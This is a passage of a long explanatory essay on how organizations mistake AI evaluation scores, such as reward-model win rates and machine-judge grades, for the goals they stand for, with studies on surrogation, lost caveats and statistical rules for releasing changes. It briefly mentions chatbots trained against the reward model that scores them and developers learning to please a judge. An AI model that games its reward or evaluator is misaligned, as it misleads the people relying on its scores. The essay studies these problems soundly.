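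But the average rating was 4.0, and the averages for different products had a standard deviation of only 0.1. A simulator that always answered 4.0 would usually be within a tenth of a point or so, with no information about the product. Each survey had about 163 respondents on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, chance alone would make the averages vary by about 0.08, so much of the apparent difference between products may be noise. Neither a simulator nor a second survey can be expected to predict that noise. Evidence that a simulator is useful for choosing products would have to show that it ranks them better than a constant guess does and comes close to the ranking a second group of people would give.

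### Reporting synthetic answers

In a chart, simulated customers' answers look the same as real ones, so whoever publishes the chart has to say where the answers came from. Studies comparing simulated users with people suggest what else to report. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results from several simulating models, because changing that model alone moved the agent's success rate by nine points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues want reports to describe the people used to check a simulator, and to say whether the ranking of agents stayed the same when people repeated some of the tasks. Wang, Hunt and colleagues treat a twin's answer as a prediction about a person, never an observation.

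The number of synthetic respondents is the detail most likely to mislead. A poll of 10,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The same formula applied to 10,000 synthetic respondents measures only how much the result might change if the company ran the model again. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so it was about as accurate as the average of eight to ten randomly chosen people. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that error would be about 18 percentage points. Adding more twins would not reduce it, because they all come from the same model.

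## How organizations forget that a score is a proxy

People who run a simulation know that its customers are simulated, and researchers who train a reward model usually know what it leaves out. A manager who sees only the resulting number may know neither. Over time, the manager may treat the number as the thing it was meant to represent, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may begin to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

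Suppose a researcher at an AI company trains a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's messages users will mark with a heart. She uses it to compare a new version of the chatbot with the current one, and writes her team a note saying that the new version scored higher on 61% of 2,000 prompts, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. She adds three caveats. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often at the end of a pleasant conversation. The company trained the new version against this same reward model, so its score is probably inflated. Almost all the prompts were in English. She recommends an A/B test before anyone decides.

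A few months later, an executive's dashboard shows "User satisfaction: 61%". Six ordinary processes could turn the note into that line and lead people to base launch decisions on it. Most of the evidence for these processes comes from accounting, missile guidance, climate science and public works, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy. Interviews with AI teams provide more direct evidence, but most of the people interviewed build products on other companies' models.

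### The score takes the name of the goal

"Predicted-heart win rate" means little to anyone outside the researcher's team. A colleague who puts the figure in a chart therefore labels it "satisfaction", which is what the team cares about. Han and colleagues did something similar at Meta when they described checking P[Love] as a way to protect user satisfaction, although they warned that it mainly captures positive tone.

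Careful people also forget that a model's output is a proxy. In *Trusting the Models*, the journalist John Fleck (2006) discusses a paper by two climate researchers, Hunt and Elliott, who simulated drought in Yucatán and wrote that their model's figures "confirm" that severe rainfall shortages are characteristic of the region. Fleck objected that the figures only show such shortages in the model, though he acknowledged that most of the paper discussed the model's limits thoughtfully. A reader replied that the simulation did match physical records of past droughts. A "satisfaction" score lacks even that support if nobody has compared it with what users say about the product.

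Some people think of the measure even when asked about the goal. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of text generation, based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 61. When asked what quality they were aiming for, some participants talked about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Most of the participants were academics, and the study predates the boom in language models that began in 2022.

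Replacing a score's label with a full description can show whether the label hides an inference. "Satisfaction rose, so users are happier" sounds true by definition, but when "satisfaction" is replaced with "the predicted rate of hearts", the claim is obviously an inference, and someone might ask for evidence. Meta's term "reward model win-rate" avoids this problem because it describes the measurement rather than the goal.

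### Reports lose their caveats

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) describes uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient usually can't check the conclusion and has to decide how far to trust the sender. The person who writes the summary therefore gains influence over a decision that formally belongs to someone else.

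The researcher's note might shrink like this:

| Document | What it contains about the new version |
|---|---|
| Researcher's note | Higher predicted-heart score on 61% of prompts (±2), three caveats, advice to run an A/B test |
| Team's weekly report | "Satisfaction win rate 61% (±2). Some caveats, see note." |
| Slide for the product review | "Satisfaction 61% (±2)" |
| Executive's dashboard | "User satisfaction: 61%" |

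In the note, 61% was how often the new version beat the old one, but on the dashboard the same number looks like the share of satisfied users.

Each of these summaries is reasonable by itself. An executive responsible for 30 products can't read 30 research notes, and March and Simon's process is part of how any large organization gets work done. But summaries preserve some kinds of uncertainty better than others. Padilla, Powell and colleagues, who study forecasts, distinguish uncertainty that people can express as a number, such as a confidence interval, from uncertainty about how well the number represents reality. The margin of error made it onto the slide because it takes up almost no room. The researcher's three caveats are all of the second kind, and none of them fits in a chart. Testing 20,000 prompts would cut the margin to 0.7 points but wouldn't resolve any of the three caveats.

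Experts themselves sometimes leave out the uncertainty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some feel it would be wrong to state it explicitly because that implies more precision than they have. Their readers then have to guess how strong the evidence is. Simplifying for people higher up is also a normal part of office work. *Somewhere Around That Number* (Borghouts, Gordon and colleagues, 2019), which interviewed spreadsheet users about uncertain data, found that one of their aims was to turn the data into something simple for other people, usually decision-makers.

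None of this shows how often a lost caveat leads to a bad decision. March and Simon offered a general theory, with the industrial companies of the 1950s in mind. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) reports that the book had more than 29,000 citations by August 2019, but that later researchers used its ideas selectively. In an AI company, the warning sign is a report that has lost every caveat except the margin of error. If that margin is two points, readers can easily assume that it covers everything the team doesn't know.

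### Confidence grows with distance

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie used 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defense officials to study how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The guidance engineers knew how much judgment went into the accuracy figures and had doubts about them. People who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures doubted them less. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons also had strong doubts. One of these skeptics was Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964, who made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue (*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"*, 2007).

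*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from it. Uncertainty is high among those closest to the technology, dips among those at a middle distance, and rises again among those furthest away. MacKenzie named the dip the certainty trough. Several pieces of research suggest this pattern, but MacKenzie presents the curve as schematic, so it doesn't show how deep the trough is or exactly who is in it.

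In the invented company, the researcher would be near the left-hand side of the graph. She thinks the new version is probably better. The vice president who makes the decision sees only the slide, has announced that the company listens to its users, and is sure the new version is better. A colleague in another department who dislikes the project thinks the number is worthless.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen disputes the trough's implication that a model's makers are the best judges of its accuracy. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), she interviewed and spent time with climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found that modelers were sometimes less able than some users to see a model's flaws. She also found it hard to separate makers from users, because people at several sites contribute to a model. In comments under Fleck's post, Lahsen repeated that modelers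 don't consistently have a "healthy skepticism" about their models, but she warned readers not to use her study for unfair attacks. Many modelers knew the pitfalls well, and one told her that modelers could easily get a bad name by believing their own models. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land* likewise describes people who work closely with climate models as aware that the models are probably wrong.

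Lahsen's objection matters for preference models because several groups contribute to them. One group writes the instructions for raters, an outside firm hires the raters, another team trains the reward model, and a fourth trains the chatbot against it. Members of each group know about some of the model's faults and rely on the others for the rest. Someone who has spent a year on a reward model may be slower to notice that it gives goodbyes high scores than a tester who has talked to the chatbot for an afternoon. The researcher's doubts are therefore useful, but a company shouldn't assume they cover every fault.

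A company can easily measure this gap in confidence. Before an A/B test, it can ask the researcher and the vice president separately how likely users are to prefer the new version. If the researcher says 70% and the vice president says 95%, and the only difference in what they have seen is that the researcher read the caveats, the vice president's extra confidence probably comes from not having read them. After a few dozen such questions, the test results would help show whose estimates were more accurate.

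### Pay and targets

The company now requires every new version to reach at least 60% on "user satisfaction" and ties part of the product team's bonus to this score.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the word surrogation and tested whether pay affects it. They drew on the psychological theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Someone asked whether users are satisfied, for example, might report the satisfaction score instead. They predicted that people would make this substitution most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less when it depended on several measures of the same goal. Two experiments supported both predictions. Using several measures may help because they sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the goal itself.

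This is the best causal evidence for any of the six processes, because the experiments compared different pay schemes directly. But the experiments leave out much of what surrounds a real target. In a company, colleagues may argue about a measure for months, which could weaken surrogation, or they may all repeat the same name for it, which could strengthen it.

A brain-imaging study fits the idea that surrogation is a mental shortcut. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity while people processed phrases naming measures or strategic objectives. The differences resembled those between concrete and abstract words, with measures resembling the concrete words. More brain activity and slower answers were associated with less surrogation. Black and colleagues take this as support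 for the view that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. The association doesn't show that a company could reduce it by slowing people down, since people who care more about the goal might both think longer and surrogate less.

A target also divides similar results into passes and failures. Levitt and March (1988), in a review of research on how organizations learn, observe that what organizations do depends on how an outcome compares with their target. With a threshold of 60%, a version that scores 61% goes ahead and one that scores 59% goes back for more work, although the difference may be due to chance.

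Surrogation is easy to confuse with gaming. A team that raises the score for its bonus, knowing that users are no happier, still remembers that the score is a proxy. The law schools that began counting taxi drivers as employed knew that the new figure was useless. Telling surrogation from gaming requires asking about a case where the measure and the goal diverge and no money is at stake, such as whether the team would prefer to release a version that users say helped them more over one with more predicted hearts. A team that is gaming the score will usually choose the more helpful version, but one that has come to believe in the score may not see the point of the question.

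### The people who knew the limits leave

The researcher takes a job at another company. Her successor inherits the dashboard, the 60% target and the code that calculates the score. The note is still on a shared drive, but he doesn't know it exists.

Levitt and March explain how an organization can keep a practice after forgetting the reasons for it. Routines preserve the lessons people drew from experience but not the experience itself, and they can outlast everyone who took part in it. They also argue that people in organizations mostly match procedures to situations instead of calculating the consequences of each choice. The successor sees that a new version is ready and runs the procedure for new versions. He would not learn from the procedure that the first version to pass had been trained against the same reward model.

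Written records could prevent this, but only six of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described making any. One of the six, a researcher at a large software company, had helped create standard cards that defined each measure. She wanted a record of why the team had chosen each measure, but found that "people are not used to documenting things". Her complaint suggests how much knowledge a team can lose when someone leaves, but it doesn't show that a team misread a score as a result. Sauder's suspicion that later law school deans felt less torn about the rankings was also untested. A company that dismisses its human raters also loses people who could have explained the labels.

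Caveats can also go out of date. The accuracy of one of Meta's reward models on live chats fell to about chance within a month. If the invented company has retrained its model since the researcher left, her note may describe faults that are gone and omit new ones, so somebody has to keep examining the model as well as keeping the file. Turnover sometimes helps, because a newcomer who hasn't been told what "satisfaction" means may ask.

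Asking why the target is 60% rather than 55% would show whether anyone at the company still knows. If the only answer is that it has always been 60%, the company has forgotten what the target was for.

### A number protects the person who decides

A year later, a new version scores 63%. Three experienced testers dislike it but can't quite explain why. The vice president releases it because, if users complain, she can show that it passed the company's own standard. If she held it back and a competitor gained users, she would have only the testers' impressions to justify her decision.

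The historian Theodore Porter discusses this kind of protection in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), describing quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He compares engineers who planned public works in France and the United States. The French state engineers of the 19th century calculated costs and benefits, but they belonged to a secure elite whose judgment few outsiders could challenge, so they kept much discretion in how they used the results. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and improved waterways, had powerful opponents in the railroads, the electric utilities and other government agencies. From the 1930s on, the Corps and its rivals developed increasingly uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis. Porter argues that the rules became strict because the officials were weak and had to defend their decisions to people who did not trust them.

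Porter's evidence is historical, and France and the United States differ in many ways besides how secure their engineers were. If he is right, a reward model's score should influence decisions most where the person deciding has the least authority. A founder with a controlling stake can delay a launch on taste, but a product manager needs a reason her superiors will accept, and "it felt off" is a poor one. OpenAI later described its testers' objections to the April 2025 update in similar terms.

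This process doesn't require anyone to forget. The vice president may know that the score is weak, but she has to give the score as her reason, and people who join later will hear only that reason. Some of what looks like surrogation from outside may be a sensible response to being blamed for one kind of mistake and not another.

The protection can also benefit other people. A rule that everyone knows makes it harder for an executive to push through a favorite project or to reject a version because she dislikes the team that built it. The testers' judgment might also be wrong, and people who disagree with them can cite a score instead of relying on rank alone.

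In a company that uses a score mainly for protection, people will tend to quote it without discussion when it is high and bring up its limitations when it is low. The minutes from a year of launch meetings should be enough to tell whether this happens.

### What people who build AI products say

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed their 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked on products such as software for transcribing clinical conversations, legal research tools and voice assistants for cars. Most used existing models through an interface instead of training their own.

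On the whole, these people trusted their scores too little for surrogation to be their main problem. Twelve of them relied on informal vibe checks, which one called "irreplaceable". They used public benchmarks to narrow their choice of model, but not to evaluate the finished product. Three used machine judges to grade their products, while another rejected the idea because he couldn't trace how such a judge produced its grades. Earlier studies found much the same. In the study of text generation, 71% of participants trusted manual inspection over automated measures. In Nahar and colleagues' study of Microsoft teams, which drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, manual testing took up about 77% of the effort.

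But some teams in the interviews chose scores because they were easy to explain or agree on. A data scientist working on content moderation had considered reporting precision and recall separately. The team instead chose the F1 score, which combines them, because it wanted one number for people who might not know what F1 was. At the large software company, designers and product managers in a meeting about evaluation were talking about users' experience, while the engineers meant something quite different. The group settled on "groundedness", or whether the customer's own documents support an answer, because product managers could understand it and the group objected to it least. Neither reason has much to do with whether groundedness measures what makes an answer good.

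The researcher there then asked what the company would do if groundedness came out at 0.5. Nobody wanted to answer, and the best reply she got was that the team would "monitor for trends". When she asked whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product, no one said anything. She thought the company might ignore a result it didn't like. A data scientist elsewhere said that when findings arrived late in a project, the usual response was to launch anyway and deal with the problem later. In all, 17 of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell from a low score whether the fault lay in the prompt, the model or the system that retrieves documents.

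The scores at these companies had too little influence, unlike the invented one, which had too much. The difference may be whether a rule links the score to a decision. Without such a rule, people can doubt or ignore the score without consequence. But when a reward model is used in training, the algorithm raises its score whether or not anyone in the company believes in it. Remembering that the score is a proxy then matters mainly when people choose what to train on and which version to release.

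Interviews with practitioners can't show whether confidence grows with distance from the product. The 19 people interviewed were researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketers, and most worked close to the product. Their skepticism fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, but he would expect the managers who read their reports to be the most confident, and van der Maden and colleagues did not set out to interview them.

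### Whether caveats reach decisions

Papers from Meta and OpenAI, including those on Llama 2, P[Love] and GDPval, warn readers about the limits of their own scores. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies forget that their scores are proxies. The people who produce the scores evidently know it, and their employers let them say so in print.

That knowledge also affected decisions at Meta, where Han and colleagues passed over the version with the most hearts and Nie and colleagues came to distrust very high win rates. In both cases, though, the people who understood the score also helped decide how to use it, so they had little need to explain its caveats to anyone else.

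It is harder to learn what happens when someone else decides. Researchers write papers for other researchers, who look for and criticize exaggerated claims, but a dashboard has no such readers. Companies also choose which papers to publish, and one willing to describe its reward model's failures publicly may handle them better than most. The April 2025 launch is the best-documented case of doubts that did reach the people deciding, but by OpenAI's account those doubts were vague, so we can learn little from it about what would happen to a caveat as specific as the researcher's.

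Caveats can also stay behind when a measure moves to another organization, as OpenAI's recommendation to use human experts did when GDPval became GDPval-AA.

*MERCI Cards* (2026), a template for documenting how a team evaluated and released a language model in a high-stakes field, has a place for such warnings. If a machine judge breaks one of the template's rules, for instance by belonging to the same model family as the system it grades, the team records this in the section on the judge and again among the limitations of the release. The team also records whether it applied the human conditions for release at all. In the invented company, such a record would put the researcher's second caveat, that the version had been trained against the model scoring it, in the same document as the 63%. The vice president could still release the version, but her successors could see what she knew when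 she made the decision.

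## When a score is good enough to decide without asking people

A company that wants a score to decide releases usually defends the score by showing that it matches people's judgments. OpenAI reported that GDPval's grader matched experts 66% of the time, and Microsoft tested Bing's machine judge against searchers' own labels. These comparisons measure how well a model judges single outputs, but a team deciding whether to release a change needs to know whether changes that raise the score also improve outcomes for users.

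*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify, separates four kinds of evidence that a company might offer for its score.

| Level | What the company compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The score and a person's judgment of the same answer | GDPval's grader and the experts |
| System | The score's ranking of several systems and people's ranking | Machine judges and TREC assessors ranking search systems |
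| User | The score and the outcome for the same users within one experiment | Whether the score accounts for a change's whole effect on those users |
| Change | Gains in the score and gains in the outcome across many past changes | P[Love] scores and hearts for ten versions of Meta's chatbot |

Only the last kind supports a release decision. Schultzberg calls it trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine, where researchers test whether a drug's effect on an early marker predicts its effect on survival. This requires many trials, and a company likewise needs many past changes, each with a score gain and an A/B test result.

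The correlation between a score and an outcome can be very high even when a change moves them in opposite directions. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a simple formula for this. In chatbot terms, half of all requests are easy, and an easy request adds α points to both the score and the user's satisfaction. A change that half the users receive adds one point to the score and takes one point from satisfaction. If both measures also vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, their correlation is

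(α² − 1) / (α² + 5)

With α = 10, this is 99/105, or 0.94. The correlation comes from the difficulty of the requests, which the change doesn't affect. A team that relied on the score would release the change and make every user less satisfied.

Evidence about users within an experiment doesn't solve the problem either. If a higher score made users happier in half of a company's past experiments and less happy in the other half, and the changes had no other effect on users, the score would fully explain the outcome within each experiment. But a team that saw the score rise in a new experiment couldn't tell whether users were happier. Schultzberg proves that surrogacy can hold within experiments without holding across them, and the reverse.

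### How noise hides a real relationship

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support chatbot. The score is the share of sampled replies that a judge rates as correct and in line with company policy. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem the chatbot solves without passing them to a person or hearing from them again within a week. He assumes a squared correlation of 0.6 between true gains in the score and true gains in the outcome, so gains in the score account for 60% of the variation in how much different changes improve the outcome.

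The team never sees the true gains. In the example, true score gains have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two percentage points), and measuring them on a limited set of tasks adds noise with a variance of 1. That makes 4/5, or 80%, of the variation in measured score gains real. True outcome gains are much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a typical A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points as well, so only half of the variation in measured outcomes is real. The squared correlation in the company's records is therefore about

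0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that saw 0.24 might throw away a useful score. Experiment results normally include standard errors, which the team can use to subtract the noise from the measured variances and recalculate. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes, this removed most of the bias, but the corrected figures were still imprecise, with a typical error of 0.17 when the true value was 0.5 and half of the measured variation was noise.

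Other problems make a weak relationship look strong. If a company calculates the score and the outcome from the same user sessions, chance variation in those sessions affects both, and in one simulation a relationship of 0.6 appeared as 0.98. Many companies also run A/B tests only on changes that have passed an earlier check. The range of recorded gains is then so narrow that subtracting the noise can remove more variation than is left, and in another of Schultzberg's examples 0.6 appeared as 1.

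Mixing different kinds of changes has a similar effect. Swapping in a stronger model may raise both the score and the outcome, while adjusting the prompt does little to either. In a log containing both kinds of change, the score and the outcome will be clearly related even if the score doesn't separate good prompt adjustments from bad ones. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups in which the score and the outcome are unrelated within each group but have a squared correlation of 0.81 when the groups are combined. Meta's engagement evaluator, which was much more accurate between capability tiers than within them, may be a real case. A team should therefore decide which changes are comparable before it calculates anything.

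### A rule for releasing, testing or rejecting

Once a company has estimated the relationship, it can turn a new score gain into a probability of harm. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company releases a change if the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is below a chosen limit, and rejects it if the chance that it improves the outcome is below the same limit. It runs an A/B test on everything in between.

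The calculation assumes that true gains follow bell curves. In the support example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. The covariance between the true gains is √0.6 × 2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.465. Dividing it by the variance of measured score gains, 4 + 1 = 5, gives a slope of 0.093, so for a measured gain of x points

predicted outcome gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

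The variance that remains around this prediction is 0.09 − 0.465²/5 ≈ 0.047, a standard deviation of 0.216 points. To keep the risk of harm at 5%, the predicted gain must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or 0.356 points. Solving for x gives

x = 0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 3.8 points

Measured score gains average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24. The upper limit of 3.8 points is therefore about 1.47 standard deviations above average, and about 7% of changes reach it. Another 2.5% fall below the lower limit of −3.9 points. The other 90% still need an A/B test.

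A gain of two points would please most product teams, but it still carries a 19% risk of leaving customers no better off or worse off. That is far above 5%, though much lower than the risk without the score, which is 43% because that share of all changes in this example fail to help.

| Squared correlation | Score gain needed | Released on the score | Rejected on the score | Sent to an A/B test |
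|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.8 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

Even a score that accounts for 90% of the variation in outcomes leaves more than two thirds of changes to be tested, because most changes do so little that their direction is hard to predict. A larger set of evaluation tasks also helps by reducing noise in the score. If the company accepts a 10% risk, halving that noise lowers the gain needed from 2.9 points to 2.4.

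The 5% limit on the chance of failing to help applies to a change that only just reaches the threshold. Most released changes score above the threshold, so on average only 2.5% of them fail to help. A team that keeps adjusting a change until it just reaches the threshold does not get this lower failure rate.

A real company also has to estimate these quantities from its own records. In 1,000 simulated sets of 200 past changes, the share of released changes that failed to help averaged 3.0%, but it exceeded the 5% limit in 13% of the sets. With 100 past changes, it exceeded the limit in 20%. Few published examples have nearly that many. Han and colleagues had ten versions, and Bougie and colleagues had 55 A/B tests.

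The bell-curve assumption matters too. Schultzberg simulated a company in which one change in five belonged to a hidden group with a weak link between score and outcome. The overall correlation was about right, but 26% of released changes failed to help, when the limit was 10%.

### The rule on Upworthy's headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, an American media site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. He started with 4,873 of the archive's 32,487 experiments and removed those with too few views and those from a period when randomization failed. He kept one headline change from each remaining experiment, which left 183. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it conveyed what readers would get.

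Score gains were only weakly related to click gains this time, with a squared correlation of 0.023 even after correcting for noise. Noise was not the main problem, since about 93% of the variation in score gains and 74% of the variation in click gains was real. The rule required a score gain of 134 points, more than the scale's maximum of 100, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly headlines stated the point of an article, but a headline can attract clicks by hiding that point. The score's failure is therefore unsurprising, and it is only weak evidence against machine judges in general. It does show that the rule can exclude a precise score that measures the wrong thing. A test of agreement with human raters could have missed this problem, because people asked the same question about clarity might have given similar ratings.

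### A judge that treats the two versions differently

Adding more evaluation tasks reduces random noise but not a judge's bias. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions being compared, the bias only makes gains look smaller. The bias is dangerous when the judge is more accurate on one version than on the other.

In Schultzberg's example, 63% of the old chatbot's replies are good and 65% of the new one's are. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. It passes 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new style is unfamiliar. The old version's pass rate is then 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%, and the new version's is 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%. The new version is two points better but scores a quarter of a point lower. Adding tasks would make the team more certain of the wrong answer.

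The bias can also favor the new version, as in the circular evaluations where a system shares a model with its judge. A company can measure the bias by having people label replies from both versions and calculating the judge's accuracy on each version separately, since a single agreement rate would hide the difference.

### What the A/B test adds

The most favorable evidence for offline scores comes from Nubank, a Brazilian-founded bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five customer-support agents that the bank improved using machine judges. The bank trusted these judges only after its human raters had agreed well enough with one another. The paper reports a strong correlation between offline scores and online results. In the most successful case, card delivery, customer satisfaction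 with the AI agent rose 37 points on the bank's scale.

Nubank still runs an A/B test before adopting a new version. Only versions with stable or better offline scores reach that test, so the bank's records probably contain few online results for versions that scored badly. The gains were also large, and the direction of a large improvement is easier to predict than that of a routine adjustment. The paper's description of its measures includes another warning, that a company can raise satisfaction with its AI agent by passing difficult customers to human staff. The company therefore has to track the share of problems the agent solves too.

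Spotify's figures suggest what a company might miss by skipping A/B tests. *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026) attributes these rollbacks to declines in "guardrail" measures, which a change is not supposed to harm. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with the release of a successful change, and it recommends using offline scores before an experiment instead of in place of one. Spotify has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells its experimentation software to other companies, although the high failure rate does not flatter its own product teams.

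An A/B test can also mislead. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which the better chatbot loses. Two chatbots each write usable emails for 90% of routine requests, but the old one's emails are mostly generic and the new one's are mostly excellent. Impressed users return to the new chatbot with harder requests. It succeeds on 70% of these, compared with 30% for the old one, but the harder requests lower its overall success rate.

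| Second request | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests | 10 | 80 |
| Success rate | 83.3% | 72.2% |

Averaged over both rounds, the old chatbot succeeds 86.7% of the time and the new one 81.1%. The new chatbot would win a test on a fixed set of requests, but the old one would win an A/B test that counted usable answers. A company could also raise its success rate by discouraging users from making difficult requests. Li shows that the two methods must agree when the new version's advantage on the same requests is large compared with both the shift in what users ask and the unevenness of the new version's performance across requests. When the methods disagree, the team should look at results for each type of request before deciding which to believe.

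### What a gate stops recording

Schultzberg's most important warning is that once the rule is in use, the company collects A/B results for a narrower range of changes. Before then, every change in its log has a result. Afterwards, the company tests only changes in the middle range, because it releases or rejects the others based on the score alone. In the support example with a 10% limit, experiments continue only for score gains between −3.0 and +2.9 points.

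The company then has no outcome data for the decisions it makes from the score alone. If large score gains stop helping users, the results of the remaining A/B tests may not change. Schultzberg proves that test results from the middle range of scores are compatible with any failure rate, from zero to 100%, among changes released without a test. Meta discovered the problem with version 12 only because it tested that version despite its high win rate.

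The remedy is the audit experiment, in which the company runs an A/B test on a random fraction of the changes that the score would release without one. Because they are chosen at random, the audited changes represent all the others. If the team chose the ones it felt unsure about, good results would be weak evidence about the rest. In the support example, audited releases should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a string of much smaller gains would be a sign that the relationship between the score and the outcome has changed.

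Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, true score gains beyond two points brought diminishing benefits and eventually harm, as might happen if developers learned to please the judge. Without audits, the company kept releasing about 19 changes per period on the score alone, and 31% of them failed to help, although the limit was 10%. A statistical alarm on the remaining A/B tests went off in only 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of releases, the alarm went off in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began, and the number of failed releases after that beginning fell from 59 per run to 23.

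The 40% audit rate applies only to releases. With a 10% limit, the rule releases 13.7% of changes and rejects 5.8%, so after these audits about 14% of all changes would still avoid an A/B test. The audits don't delay releases, because the company can release a change to most users and keep a small comparison group on the old version. The company can't find wrongly rejected changes unless it audits some rejections too, which is less attractive because it means giving users something that is probably worse.

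### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Few teams can ask people about every answer, but most can afford to check a few hundred. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the dilemma. The small human sample gives an imprecise result, and the large machine-labeled sample gives a biased one, partly because machine judges tend to avoid extreme grades. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the human sample to measure the machine's average error and then removes that error from the large sample:

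estimate = machine average on unchecked items + (human average − machine average on checked items)

Suppose a machine judge approves 70% of 10,000 answers. People and the machine then both judge another 400 answers, chosen at random. People approve 63% of them and the machine approves 72%. The machine's approval rate is nine points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 70% + (63% − 72%) = 61%. This is lower than 63% because the 400 answers seem to have been slightly better than the 10,000, as the machine approved 72% of them compared with 70%.

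The gain in precision depends on how often the machine and the people disagree about individual answers. If the machine approved 48 of the 400 answers that people rejected, and rejected 12 that people approved, the results are:

| Method | Estimated approval | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 70% | ±0.9 points |
| Human labels only | 63% | ±4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 61% | ±3.8 points |
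| The same with a weight of 0.7 (PPI++) | 61.6% | ±3.5 points |

The machine-only result is the least accurate even though it has the smallest margin of error, because that margin doesn't include the nine-point bias. Yet this judge agrees with people on 85% of answers, which many teams would consider good enough.

The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which gives the correction a weight from 0 (the human average alone) to 1 (the full formula), depending on how closely the machine's labels correlate with the human ones. If the machine's labels are useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is just the human average.

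The checked answers have to be a random sample. If reviewers look mainly at conversations that users complained about, the formula will apply the machine's error on those conversations to all the others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes that earlier answers don't influence which items people check. Some recent versions relax this assumption, but a team that uses earlier answers to choose what to check next can't use the simple formula.

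The correction estimates what the 400 reviewers, who are not users, would have said about all the answers, so any mistakes they share remain in the result. A company that corrected both versions' scores this way could fairly compare their approval rates, but it would still need a record of past changes to know whether approval predicts anything it cares about.

### How much a machine judge can save

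Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculate how many human labels a judge can replace when a team corrects its bias in this way. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels on the same items, even an unlimited supply of machine labels multiplies the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example above, ρ² is about 0.46, so 400 human labels could give at most the precision of about 740. Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, no other unbiased method can do better unless it uses information about the individual items.

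They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's labels are no more accurate than the judged model's answers, so the saving is at most a factor of two. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a judge labels 90 of its 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so half of its flags are mistaken. That gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a maximum saving of a factor of 1.8.

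Without correction, a judge that is weaker than the models it scores can rank them in reverse. Suppose models are scored by how often they agree with the judge on 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the judge answers 84 correctly. Model A gets those 84 right and four more, and model B gets the 84 right and eight more. When a model and the judge are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so A agrees with the judge on 96 questions and B on only 92. B is more accurate but scores lower, because every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against it.

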